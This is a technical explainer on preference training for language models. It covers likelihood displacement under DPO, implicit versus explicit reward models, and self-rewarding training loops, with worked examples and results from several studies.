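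Adding an SFT term to DPO made little difference unless it changed the likelihood of preferred responses. When it did, it could move the model either toward or past the likelihood at which performance peaks. This helps explain why the experiments on likelihood terms disagree. The term can help a model whose preferred answers have become too unlikely, but a model that has just been through SFT on similar answers may already assign them too much probability.

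To find the point at which a falling likelihood becomes harmful, Shi and colleagues propose watching the entropy and the combined probability of the ten most probable next tokens. With only two tokens, the entropy might change like this during training:

| Stage | Preferred token | Other token | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Some displacement | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
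| More displacement | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Severe displacement | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

Entropy rises while the preferred token loses its lead and falls once another token has taken over. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy often started to fall at the same point as win probability. In the hinge-loss runs, which failed differently, entropy kept rising while the ten most probable tokens together lost probability. Sampling therefore picked unusual tokens more often, which can make a model switch languages mid-answer. A developer can monitor entropy and the combined probability of the top ten tokens without a judge, but these only measure how the distribution is changing, not whether the replacement answers are good.

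*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimization in other models too, with consistent patterns for DPO, IPO and SLiC at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and across different limits on how far the model could move from its reference model.

### When preference training is maximum likelihood

SFT and training with a logistic ranking loss are both maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the model that makes the observed data most probable. In SFT the data are the demonstrations, so training raises the model's probability of writing them, whereas a logistic ranking loss treats the judges' choices as the data and raises the predicted probability of those choices. A model can predict the choices better while its own probability of writing the chosen responses falls, so maximum likelihood estimation on the choices does not prevent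 displacement.

Swamy and colleagues use the second sense to ask whether the full RLHF pipeline can find anything that direct preference training can't. They prove that, in an idealized case, it finds the same model:

1. Allow only reward models that equal the summed log probability of some language model in the set under consideration.
2. Fit the reward model to the preference pairs with the logistic loss. The best one is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the language model that direct training on summed log probabilities would have chosen.
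3. Run reinforcement learning on $\hat r$ with an entropy bonus of weight one. The best policy is proportional to $e^{\hat r}$, which is $\hat\pi$ again.

The second stage only undoes the logarithm. The result holds for any number of preference pairs, however few responses they cover, if both stages reach their exact optimum and the reward models and language models correspond one to one. If a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus, the pipeline gives the same model as DPO, assuming also that the set of language models contains the ideal solutions.

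There is also reason to expect the longer route to do worse. A reward model can't contain more information about the judges than the preference pairs it learned from, and sampling new responses adds no human judgments.

In practice, online training with a separate reward model did better than offline training. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout so that a difference in training algorithm couldn't affect the comparison. The offline models learned from the original preference pairs. For the online models, the team trained a reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same SFT model, then sampled 25 summaries per post and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. GPT-4o judged the online models' summaries to be better, even when both kinds of training used the same number of updates. A round of online training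 also improved models that had already been through offline DPO.

Several explanations for the advantage failed further tests. Nearly tripling the online training data by adding prompts barely changed the results, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples just made the optimization easier. The advantage also remained when all the pairs came from a single SFT model, so it didn't come from the variety of the human preference data. Both kinds of training used the same form of regularization, so better control by the reference model can't be the whole reason either.

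Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. In their maze example, a policy must choose the right direction at every junction to produce a good path, but recognizing one only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A network trained as a reward model can learn this simple rule from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches only among the language models that are best according to some simple rule, while direct training has to search among all language models, including many that fit the same comparisons through complicated rules.

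Two findings support this account for summarization. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is simple. A reward model with its own output layer also predicted held-out preferences better than the same network did when its score had to be a sum of token log probabilities. The score seems harder to learn when it must also determine what text the model generates.

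Swamy and colleagues present this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. That description is fair, since they argue by elimination and tested one task with older, fairly small models. The hypothesis can be tested further on tasks where checking an answer is about as hard as writing it. There, a separate reward model and online training should lose most of their advantage over fitting the likelihood directly.

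## How well a model's likelihood judges answers

After training fits a model's likelihood to preferences, a developer may want to use that likelihood to score responses that nobody has compared. The usual test is ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing gets 50% of pairs right, and it gets the full order of four responses right one time in 24 on average.

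Ranking accuracy depends on which score the developer uses. Three different scores are often called "likelihood," and they can rank the same pair of answers differently.

| Score | Preferred response, 20 tokens | Rejected response, 10 tokens | Which scores higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log probability | -20 | -12 | Rejected |
| Average log probability | -1.0 | -1.2 | Preferred |
| Log ratio to a reference model that gives sums of -25 and -11 | +5 | -1 | Preferred |

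The log ratio is DPO's implicit reward without the factor $\beta$. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use "ranking accuracy" for accuracy measured with the sum or the average, and "reward accuracy" for accuracy measured with the log ratio. They consider the sum more important in practice because a model generates text from its likelihood, not from the ratio.

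### Likelihood and quality before preference training

A pretrained model's likelihood measures how typical a text is. Typical text is often good, so researchers long used likelihood as a rough measure of quality. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) tested this by asking crowd workers to rate responses from a wide range of likelihoods on a five-point scale. Ratings generally rose with likelihood, but they fell for the most likely responses, which in extreme cases were repetitive or nonsensical. The paper calls this the likelihood trap.

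A biased coin shows why the most probable text can be abnormal. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which almost never happens. Its average log probability per flip is -0.51, while ordinary sequences, with about 60 heads, average close to -0.67, the negative of the coin's entropy. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposes that text behaves the same way and finds that high-quality text from both people and models mostly has a log probability near the model's negative entropy rather than near the maximum.

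*Mirostat* (2020) reports that when a model wrote 900-token texts using only its most probable tokens, the text became more and more predictable and began to repeat itself. When the model could choose from a much wider range of tokens, the text became less predictable and lost coherence. Human text settled at a steady level of predictability, without repeating itself or losing coherence.

A score that sums token log-probabilities can rank an empty response above a good one. Suppose a translation model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending its output immediately, and 0.7 to each of the 20 tokens in a good translation. The good translation has a likelihood of 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, so the empty response ranks higher.

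These studies predate current chat models. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) points out that alignment trains a model to produce only text that a reward model rates highly, so the old relation between likelihood and quality may not hold for aligned models. Some newer evidence suggests that the most likely responses are still not the best. The best Command R models in the study by Shi and colleagues gave preferred responses a middling likelihood. Response quality fell by half in the 2026 experiment that rewarded high average log probability.

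### What preference training does to the ranking

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for ten pretrained or SFT models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, and found it low on most of the common preference datasets. SFT on the preferred responses hardly improved it.

More surprisingly, models trained with DPO or RLHF also stayed below 60% on most datasets. The table shows their results on AlpacaFarm's validation pairs, along with the accuracy that perfect training would give. That accuracy depends on $\beta$, so the table gives the median over a range of $\beta$ values.

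| Model | Sum, measured (%) | Sum, ideal (%) | Average, measured (%) | Average, ideal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B chat | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

The sum does worse than guessing, probably because people usually prefer the longer response and the sum penalizes length.

The ideal comes from the formula for DPO's best policy, applied to one pair. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$, then

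$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The trained model ranks a pair correctly if it makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. If 80% of raters favor the preferred response and $\beta = 0.1$, perfect training multiplies its likelihood relative to the rejected response by $4^{10}$, or about a million. The ranking is then correct unless the reference model makes the rejected response more than about a million times as likely as the preferred one, a gap of 13.9 in summed log probability. Long responses can easily differ by more than that, so even a perfectly trained model can have a ranking accuracy below 100%.

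The measured gap of 19 to 59 points is a somewhat unfair comparison, because the ideal assumes perfect training on these exact pairs, which the models' developers may never have used. But Chen and colleagues found a similar problem on training data when they ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, training had corrected less than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. It mostly widened the gap between the two answers in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

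This follows from the DPO loss. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected response a summed log probability that is $c$ higher than the chosen response's. The pair's loss starts at 0.693, and the trained model makes up the whole lead exactly when that loss is at or below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. Until then, it still ranks the rejected response higher.

| Reference model's lead for the rejected response, $c$ | Loss needed to correct the order, $\beta = 0.1$ |
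|---|---|
| 5 | 0.474 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

Training can therefore reduce the loss substantially without changing the order of most pairs. However, the paper's title overstates this result. RRHF trains the likelihood directly, and it did improve how well the likelihood ranks answers. After DPO, the likelihood often still ranks pairs in the wrong order, but the log ratio can learn the preferences, as it did in the experiments by Liu, Liu and Cohan. Anyone who uses a DPO model as a judge should therefore keep the reference model and compute the ratio.

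As in the SimPO margin experiments, models that ranked answers more accurately didn't always write better ones. When Pythia 2.8B was trained with DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

### Implicit and explicit rewards on new data

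The natural alternative to the log ratio is an explicit reward model, meaning an ordinary reward model with its own output layer. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on new pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others.

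Lin and colleagues compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model. On pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward lost 3% accuracy on average and 7% at most. The implicit reward also did worse when they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the source of the responses. The two kinds of model had different learning rates and numbers of training passes, so the way they compute the reward may not explain the whole gap.

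In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models with the same data, loss, starting model and learning rate. They used six starting models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect math solutions. They also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase or translate the UltraFeedback test responses to change the wording but keep the meaning. The table gives average ranking accuracy.

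| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench math | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
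| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench math | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 47.5 |

The implicit reward was worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and often as good or better when the subject changed, especially on code. Each test set has 200 pairs, which gives a single model's accuracy a standard error of about three points, so the small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

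The implicit reward's lead on RewardBench math is hard to interpret. The reward scored 73.7% after training on chat data but only 51.5% after training on math, so the higher score probably doesn't reflect a learned ability to judge mathematics. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards sometimes do better on new subjects.

Razin and colleagues also found a gap of more than ten points on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, where Lin and colleagues saw almost none. One possible reason is that Razin and colleagues used only 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained until the models ranked over 99% of them correctly, which may have caused the implicit reward to overfit to particular words.

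### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden embedding of the complete response. Razin and colleagues analyzed one training step on a preference pair, assuming that the hidden embeddings stay fixed. The reward of a new response then changes in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_w - h_l \rangle,$$

where the three vectors are the embeddings of the new, preferred and rejected responses. Only the embeddings matter. If "absolutely" has an embedding close to that of "yes", training the model to prefer "yes" also raises "absolutely".

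For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the new response and a token in a training response. Each term multiplies the inner product of the two contexts' embeddings by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a new token $a$, whose context gives the next-token distribution $p$, and a token $b$ from the preferred response, whose context gives $q$, the coefficient is

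$$\rho = \mathbf{1}[a = b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\, q(v),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is one if the tokens are identical and zero otherwise. Suppose both contexts give "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and "no" 0.1, and the preferred response is "yes".

| New token | Calculation | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.42 | +0.42 |
| sure | 0 - 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.42 | -0.48 |
| no | 0 - 0.1 - 0.5 + 0.42 | -0.18 |

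Raising the probability of "yes" lowers that of "sure" more than that of "no", because words with similar meanings tend to be probable in the same places and so compete for the same probability. The rejected response's terms have the opposite sign, so they can raise the reward of other responses with the same meaning.

Razin and colleagues prove a limit on implicit rewards for single-token responses when the embeddings are fixed. Training then changes only the output vectors of tokens that appear in the training responses, so if neither token in a new pair appeared there, their implicit rewards stay equal and ranking accuracy remains at 50%. An explicit reward model can still rank the pair correctly if the embeddings separate good responses from bad ones.

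The implicit reward did even worse in an experiment that trained all the weights. Four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters learned to prefer agreement with a statement, from handwritten responses such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no". The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had reversed the order. The test had just two paraphrases on each side, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't indicate how often ordinary judgements go wrong.

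### Other explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues suggested that the implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network must also generate the answers. Razin and colleagues dispute that this explains ranking accuracy. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the model's total probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a billion tries and $\delta/\beta = 5$, the limit is 148. The trained model could then rank answers perfectly and still write a correct one only about once in seven million tries.

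To test whether the implicit reward is a worse judge because it relies on a model that must also generate answers, researchers trained Pythia 1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is thought to be hard in general. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, even though the model generated no correct routes. The need to generate answers therefore doesn't seem to explain why the implicit reward is a worse judge, though it may still help explain why models trained with RLHF write better answers than those trained with DPO.

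Two further tests on Llama 3.1 8B looked at possible causes of the gap. In the first, an explicit reward model that averaged the embeddings of all the tokens behaved like the standard one, which uses only the embedding at the end of a response. This suggests that embeddings from the unfinished response, which the implicit reward also depends on, don't explain its weakness. In the second, removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap, so the weakness also affects plain summed log probability, the score in CPO's ranking term. Razin and colleagues didn't test SimPO's average log probability, but dividing by length wouldn't obviously make a score less sensitive to wording.

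Razin and colleagues also trained a model to answer whether a response was correct, and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. This reward was about as robust to paraphrase and translation as the explicit reward, even though it also comes from next-token probabilities. The implicit reward therefore seems to be less robust because it scores a response by the probability of its own words, not because it uses token probabilities.

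### Reward information without preference training

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) view likelihood much more favorably. In *Generalist Reward Models*, they argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model, and they call its score the endogenous reward.

Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behavior of an expert who is assumed to be pursuing it. Suppose the writers of the training text chose each token to maximize an unknown reward plus an entropy bonus. The model's raw token scores then estimate the value of choosing each token, including the rewards that will follow. Subtracting the value of the next position leaves the reward for that token alone:

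$$r(s_t, y_t) = \alpha \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, $V$ is the expected future value from that point, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. When we add up the tokens, every $V$ except the first cancels. The total is $\alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$, which has the same form as the reward in the earlier argument from an entropy bonus. For ranking, the endogenous reward is therefore exactly the summed log probability, with the length bias and wording problems that come with it.

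The theory depends on its assumption about the writers. Much of the text that developers train models on is wrong, careless or written for other purposes, and models assign higher likelihood to whatever is common in it. Li and colleagues also prove that the predicted preferences can differ from the true ones by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon / 2$, where $H$ is the response length in tokens and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log probability. This limit is loose: with $\alpha = 1$, $H = 200$ and $\varepsilon$ of only 0.01, it equals 1, the largest difference possible, so it rules nothing out.

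On RM-Bench, a test for reward models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ranked 70.2% of answer pairs correctly by summed log probability, without further training. A leading explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 70.1%, and asking the same Qwen model whether each answer was correct gave 64.6%. Likelihood was much more accurate on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%) than on math (56.7%), code (53.2%) and the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard (49.4%).

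Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been through preference training as well as SFT, so its score doesn't show what next-token prediction alone provides. Li and colleagues describe the results as initial.

The prompt also affects how accurately likelihood ranks answers. In a test with preferences from different fields, the same model ranked 76.9% of academic pairs correctly when its instructions described an academic setting, but 30.4% when they described entertainment. Li and colleagues present this as flexibility, since a developer can change the criterion by changing the instructions. A measure of typicality would be expected to behave the same way, because the instructions change which kind of answer is typical.

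A model may contain information about answer quality that its likelihood doesn't reflect. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the internal representations of ordinary language models could detect reward signals. An explicit reward model also relies on internal representations, which fits Razin and colleagues' explanation of why it generalizes better to new wording.

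### When the score can label data

A fitted log ratio is reasonable for labeling pairs that closely resemble its training pairs, including in who wrote the responses. Even then, accuracy in Razin and colleagues' UltraFeedback test was 65%, so about one label in three was wrong. The log ratio is much less reliable for comparing translations, paraphrases or answers by models with different writing styles.

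Training alters how a model writes, so its latest answers usually differ from those the reward was trained on. Lin and colleagues used explicit and implicit rewards separately to label new training pairs for Gemma 2B. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. *AgentRM* (2025) likewise found that explicit reward models outperformed both implicit rewards and a language model acting as judge on tasks in which a model takes many steps in an environment.

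Explicit reward models can also misjudge answers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) concludes that current reward models score reasoning for consistent structure rather than correctness. If an explicit reward disagrees with the language model's likelihood, a developer can't assume that the explicit reward is right.

The safest check is to have people or a program label a few hundred response pairs from the data the score will be used on, then measure how often the score agrees with the labels. It is also useful to paraphrase both responses in each pair, because if their order often changes when the meaning doesn't, the score is responding to wording. A raw likelihood without preference training may be good enough to filter out answers that don't suit a chat prompt, but it performs near chance on code and hard pairs, so it is a poor way to decide which of two plausible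 answers is correct.

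## Preference loops in which the model ranks its own outputs

If a developer trains a model on pairs that its own fitted likelihood has labeled, the retrained model can label the next batch. Repeating this gives a self-rewarding loop, in which each round has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score every response with the model's own probabilities, using either its log probability or its log ratio to an earlier copy of the model.
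3. Pair the highest-scoring response, as preferred, with the lowest-scoring one, as rejected.
4. Train the model on these pairs with a ranking loss, usually DPO's, and start the next round from the result.

The name "self-rewarding" comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), but Yuan, Pang and colleagues have the model grade responses in writing instead of scoring them by likelihood. The model reads a response together with grading instructions, writes a short evaluation and ends with a score from 0 to 5. The instructions, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reproduce in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, award one point each for relevance, covering much of the question, usefully answering its basic elements, the clear organization expected of an AI assistant, and expert quality. Unlike a log probability, a written evaluation can favor a response that the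 model would rarely write. The model is still labeling its own outputs, though, and its evaluations are useful only if it can follow the grading instructions.

### What an ideal loop does

Each round looks for the model with the highest average reward after a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. If the reference model is the latest model, $\pi_t$, the solution has the same form as in the derivation of DPO:

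$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r_t(x, y)/\beta}.$$

This assumes exact optimization, training pairs that cover every response, an unchanged $\beta$, and a reference that the developer resets to the latest model each round. It also assumes that training reproduces the size of the reward differences as well as their order. Substituting the two likelihood scores for $r_t$ gives

$$r_t = \log \pi_t: \quad \pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1 + 1/\beta} \qquad\qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{t-1}}: \quad \pi_{t+1} \propto \frac{\pi_t^2}{\pi_{t-1}}.$$

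With two possible answers, the log probability reward multiplies the log odds between them by $1 + 1/\beta$ every round. The log ratio reward instead adds the same amount to the log odds as the previous round did.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and there are two possible answers. The previous model gave each a probability of 50%, and the current model gives one 60% and the other 40%. The odds of the favored answer start at 1.5. The log probability reward squares these odds each round, while the log ratio reward multiplies them by 1.5. The table shows the probability of the favored answer.

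| Round | Reward: log probability | Reward: log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 84% | 77% |
| 3 | 96% | 84% |

The calculation is the same whether the favored answer is right or wrong, so when that answer is wrong, the loop turns a slight preference for it into near certainty. The loop also removes harmless variety. With the log probability reward, two equally good answers that start with probabilities of 51% and 49% reach 93% and 7% after six rounds.

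A smaller $\beta$ speeds up the log probability loop a great deal. At $\beta = 0.1$, one round takes the favored answer from 60% to 99%. In the log ratio loop, $\beta$ cancels out, but the loop has a different relation to it. If DPO produced the starting model from a reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and an outside reward $r$, then $t$ rounds of the loop give

$$\pi_t \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(t+1)\,r/\beta}.$$

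This is the model that the original DPO training would have produced with $\beta/(t+1)$ in place of $\beta$. Three ideal rounds therefore have the same effect as running the original training with a quarter of the KL penalty. They increase the influence of the outside judgements on the model but add no new outside judgements.

Real loops differ from this ideal most in their labels, which record only which response scored higher and treat it as the certain winner. The logistic loss then has no finite minimum, because widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards always lowers it. How much the model changes in a round therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. Real loops also train on only a tiny sample of the possible responses, so their effect on the rest depends on how the network generalizes.

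### Sharpening and its coverage condition

A loop that adds no information might still improve a model if the model can already produce better answers than it usually does. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) develop this idea in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* and call the process sharpening. Computing the likelihood of a given response takes one pass through the network, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no efficient method is known. Sampling one token at a time can miss that response. Training can do the search in advance, so that the model writes its most likely response directly.

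Two methods train a model on its own ranked outputs, using log probability as the reward. One samples many responses per prompt and runs SFT on the most likely one. The other fits the KL-penalized reward to pairs of samples. Its optimum is proportional to $\pi^{1+1/\beta}$, the same as for one round of the ideal loop. As the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ approaches zero, this optimum puts all its probability on the most likely response.

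Whether sampling can find that response depends on how often the model already writes it. If $y^*(x)$ is the most likely response to prompt $x$, the coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

A model that gives its top response a probability of 1% on every prompt has a coefficient of 100. Because the coefficient averages inverse probabilities, a few prompts where the top response is very unlikely can dominate it. If the top response has a probability of one half on 99% of prompts and one in a million on the rest, the coefficient is about 10,000. Longer responses also tend to raise the coefficient, since a 200-token response with a probability of 0.9 per token has a likelihood of less than one in a billion.

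Huang and colleagues prove that any method that can only sample from the model and read likelihoods needs, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of prompts on which it may fail. SFT on the most likely sample comes close to this limit. The pairwise method needs only two samples per prompt, but it requires a clear gap between the top response and the runner-up. The starting model must also give enough probability to the responses of every model that training might select. The requirements are weaker if a response close to the most likely one is good enough, and reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can sometimes avoid them.

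The theory shows when a model can learn to write its most likely response, but not whether that response is good. Some evidence suggests that it is for short, checkable tasks. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, and found that drawing 50 answers and keeping the most likely was often more accurate than taking the most probable token at each step. On a set of math problems, correct answers from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini had noticeably higher likelihoods than incorrect ones. The likelihood trap is a reason to doubt that the most likely response is also good in open-ended writing.

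### What a guarantee for repeated rounds covers

Sharpening theory covers one round with a fixed reward. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend it to a loop in which the reward is the latest model's log probability. They define failure as giving the model's own top response too little probability. For a single round, they prove that the failure rate can be as high as about $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, leaving out a factor for the size of the model class, where $n$ is the number of training pairs and $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model. After $T$ rounds, the chance that the top response has a probability of at most $1 - \delta$ is bounded, up to logarithmic factors, by

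$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}.$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the loop gives its top response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log probability between the top response and the runner-up. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model, and that this explains the success of self-rewarding training.

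The bound supports a much weaker conclusion, because more rounds can improve it by a factor of two at most. The minimum $c$ includes the starting model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, and the term that shrinks with more rounds is never larger than the term that doesn't. A poor starting model also still weakens the bound by lowering $c$.

The theorem's definition of failure matters even more, because it considers only confidence and not correctness. In the two-answer example, a loop that raises a wrong answer from 60% to 96% counts as a success. Fu and colleagues nevertheless describe their result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

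### DICE: gains for two rounds

Chen, Liu and colleagues built a loop called DICE on the log ratio. They started from two models that had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback. One was Zephyr 7B and the other was the Llama 3 8B Base model from the SimPO study. In each round, the current model wrote 16 responses per prompt and scored them by

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)}{\pi_{t-1}(y \mid x)} - \alpha |y|,$$

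where $|y|$ is the response's length in characters. In the first round, $\pi_{t-1}$ is the SFT model from before DPO, so the score carries what DPO learned from outside labels. The best and worst responses formed a pair. The team mixed these with some of the original UltraFeedback pairs and trained on about 9,600 pairs per round, with the latest model as the reference.

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with a loop that uses written verdicts for comparison.

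| Round | Zephyr, DICE | Zephyr, written verdicts | Llama 3, DICE | Llama 3, written verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.7 | 12.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 25.1 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 27.6 | 21.8 |
| 3 | 14.0 | 14.0 | 20.6 | 16.9 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the third round lost most of it. On Arena-Hard, which the team didn't use for tuning, two rounds of DICE raised Llama 3 from 22.3% to 39.1% and Zephyr from 10.2% to 18.5%. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gains, because two more rounds of DPO on the original pairs raised Llama 3 to only 21.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and lowered Zephyr to 5.0%.

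The labels worked partly because the implicit reward was fairly accurate on the model's own samples. It agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data.

The ideal loop suggests another reason for the rise and the fall. If each round acts like a reduction of the original $\beta$, early rounds should help a model that DPO had kept too close to its reference, and later rounds should move it too far away. Liu, Liu and Cohan saw the same pattern when they lowered $\beta$ directly on a Mistral model, where results were best at 0.01 and worse below it. This can't be the whole explanation, because DICE also trains on fresh samples and corrects for length. Chen, Liu and colleagues instead suspect that reusing the same prompts every round caused the fall, but they didn't test this.

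### Errors that build up over rounds

A loop that starts from a less informative score can lose accuracy much sooner. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *CREAM*, using Llama 3 and Llama 2 models of about 7 billion parameters. They ran SFT on about 3,400 example conversations, then ranked five responses per prompt by the log ratio of their likelihoods under the latest and initial models. No preference data had gone into that ratio, so at first it measured only how SFT had changed the likelihoods.

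The prompts included training questions, without their answers, from five benchmarks of science, common sense and grade-school math. The table gives Llama 3's average accuracy on the test questions. The last column shows the results with CREAM's consistency check added.

| Round | Loop alone | Loop with CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| 1 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 80.7 | 83.4 |
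| 3 | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| 5 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

Without the check, accuracy rose slightly in the first round, then fell by a larger amount each round, as expected if each model learned from worse labels than the last. The weaker Llama 2 dropped from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds. When an external reward model with access to the benchmark answers supplied the labels instead, Llama 2 rose to 59.4%, so the labels were the main problem.

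In the ideal log ratio loop, successive models rank responses in the same order. Wang, He and colleagues measured the actual agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of response pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was -0.22 between the first two models in the loop and -0.08 between the next two, so successive models disagreed slightly more often than they agreed. The errors therefore weren't simply a fixed mistake growing stronger; much of the ranking was apparently noise, and training treated it as certain.

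### Shrinking contrast between the pairs

A loop can also run out of useful pairs. In the two-answer example, two random samples contain both answers 48% of the time at the start, but only 7% of the time once the favored answer has reached 96%. The other pairs contain the same answer twice, so there is nothing to compare. Real responses rarely repeat word for word, but they can become so similar that the model learns little from choosing between them.

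In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed this in a loop with written verdicts. GPT-4o-mini graded the preferred and rejected responses of a Llama 3.1 8B model in every round. The difference between the grades shrank to about a ninth of its initial size, while the responses' internal representations became more alike. The team blames a loss of diversity, which earlier work had found after reinforcement learning.

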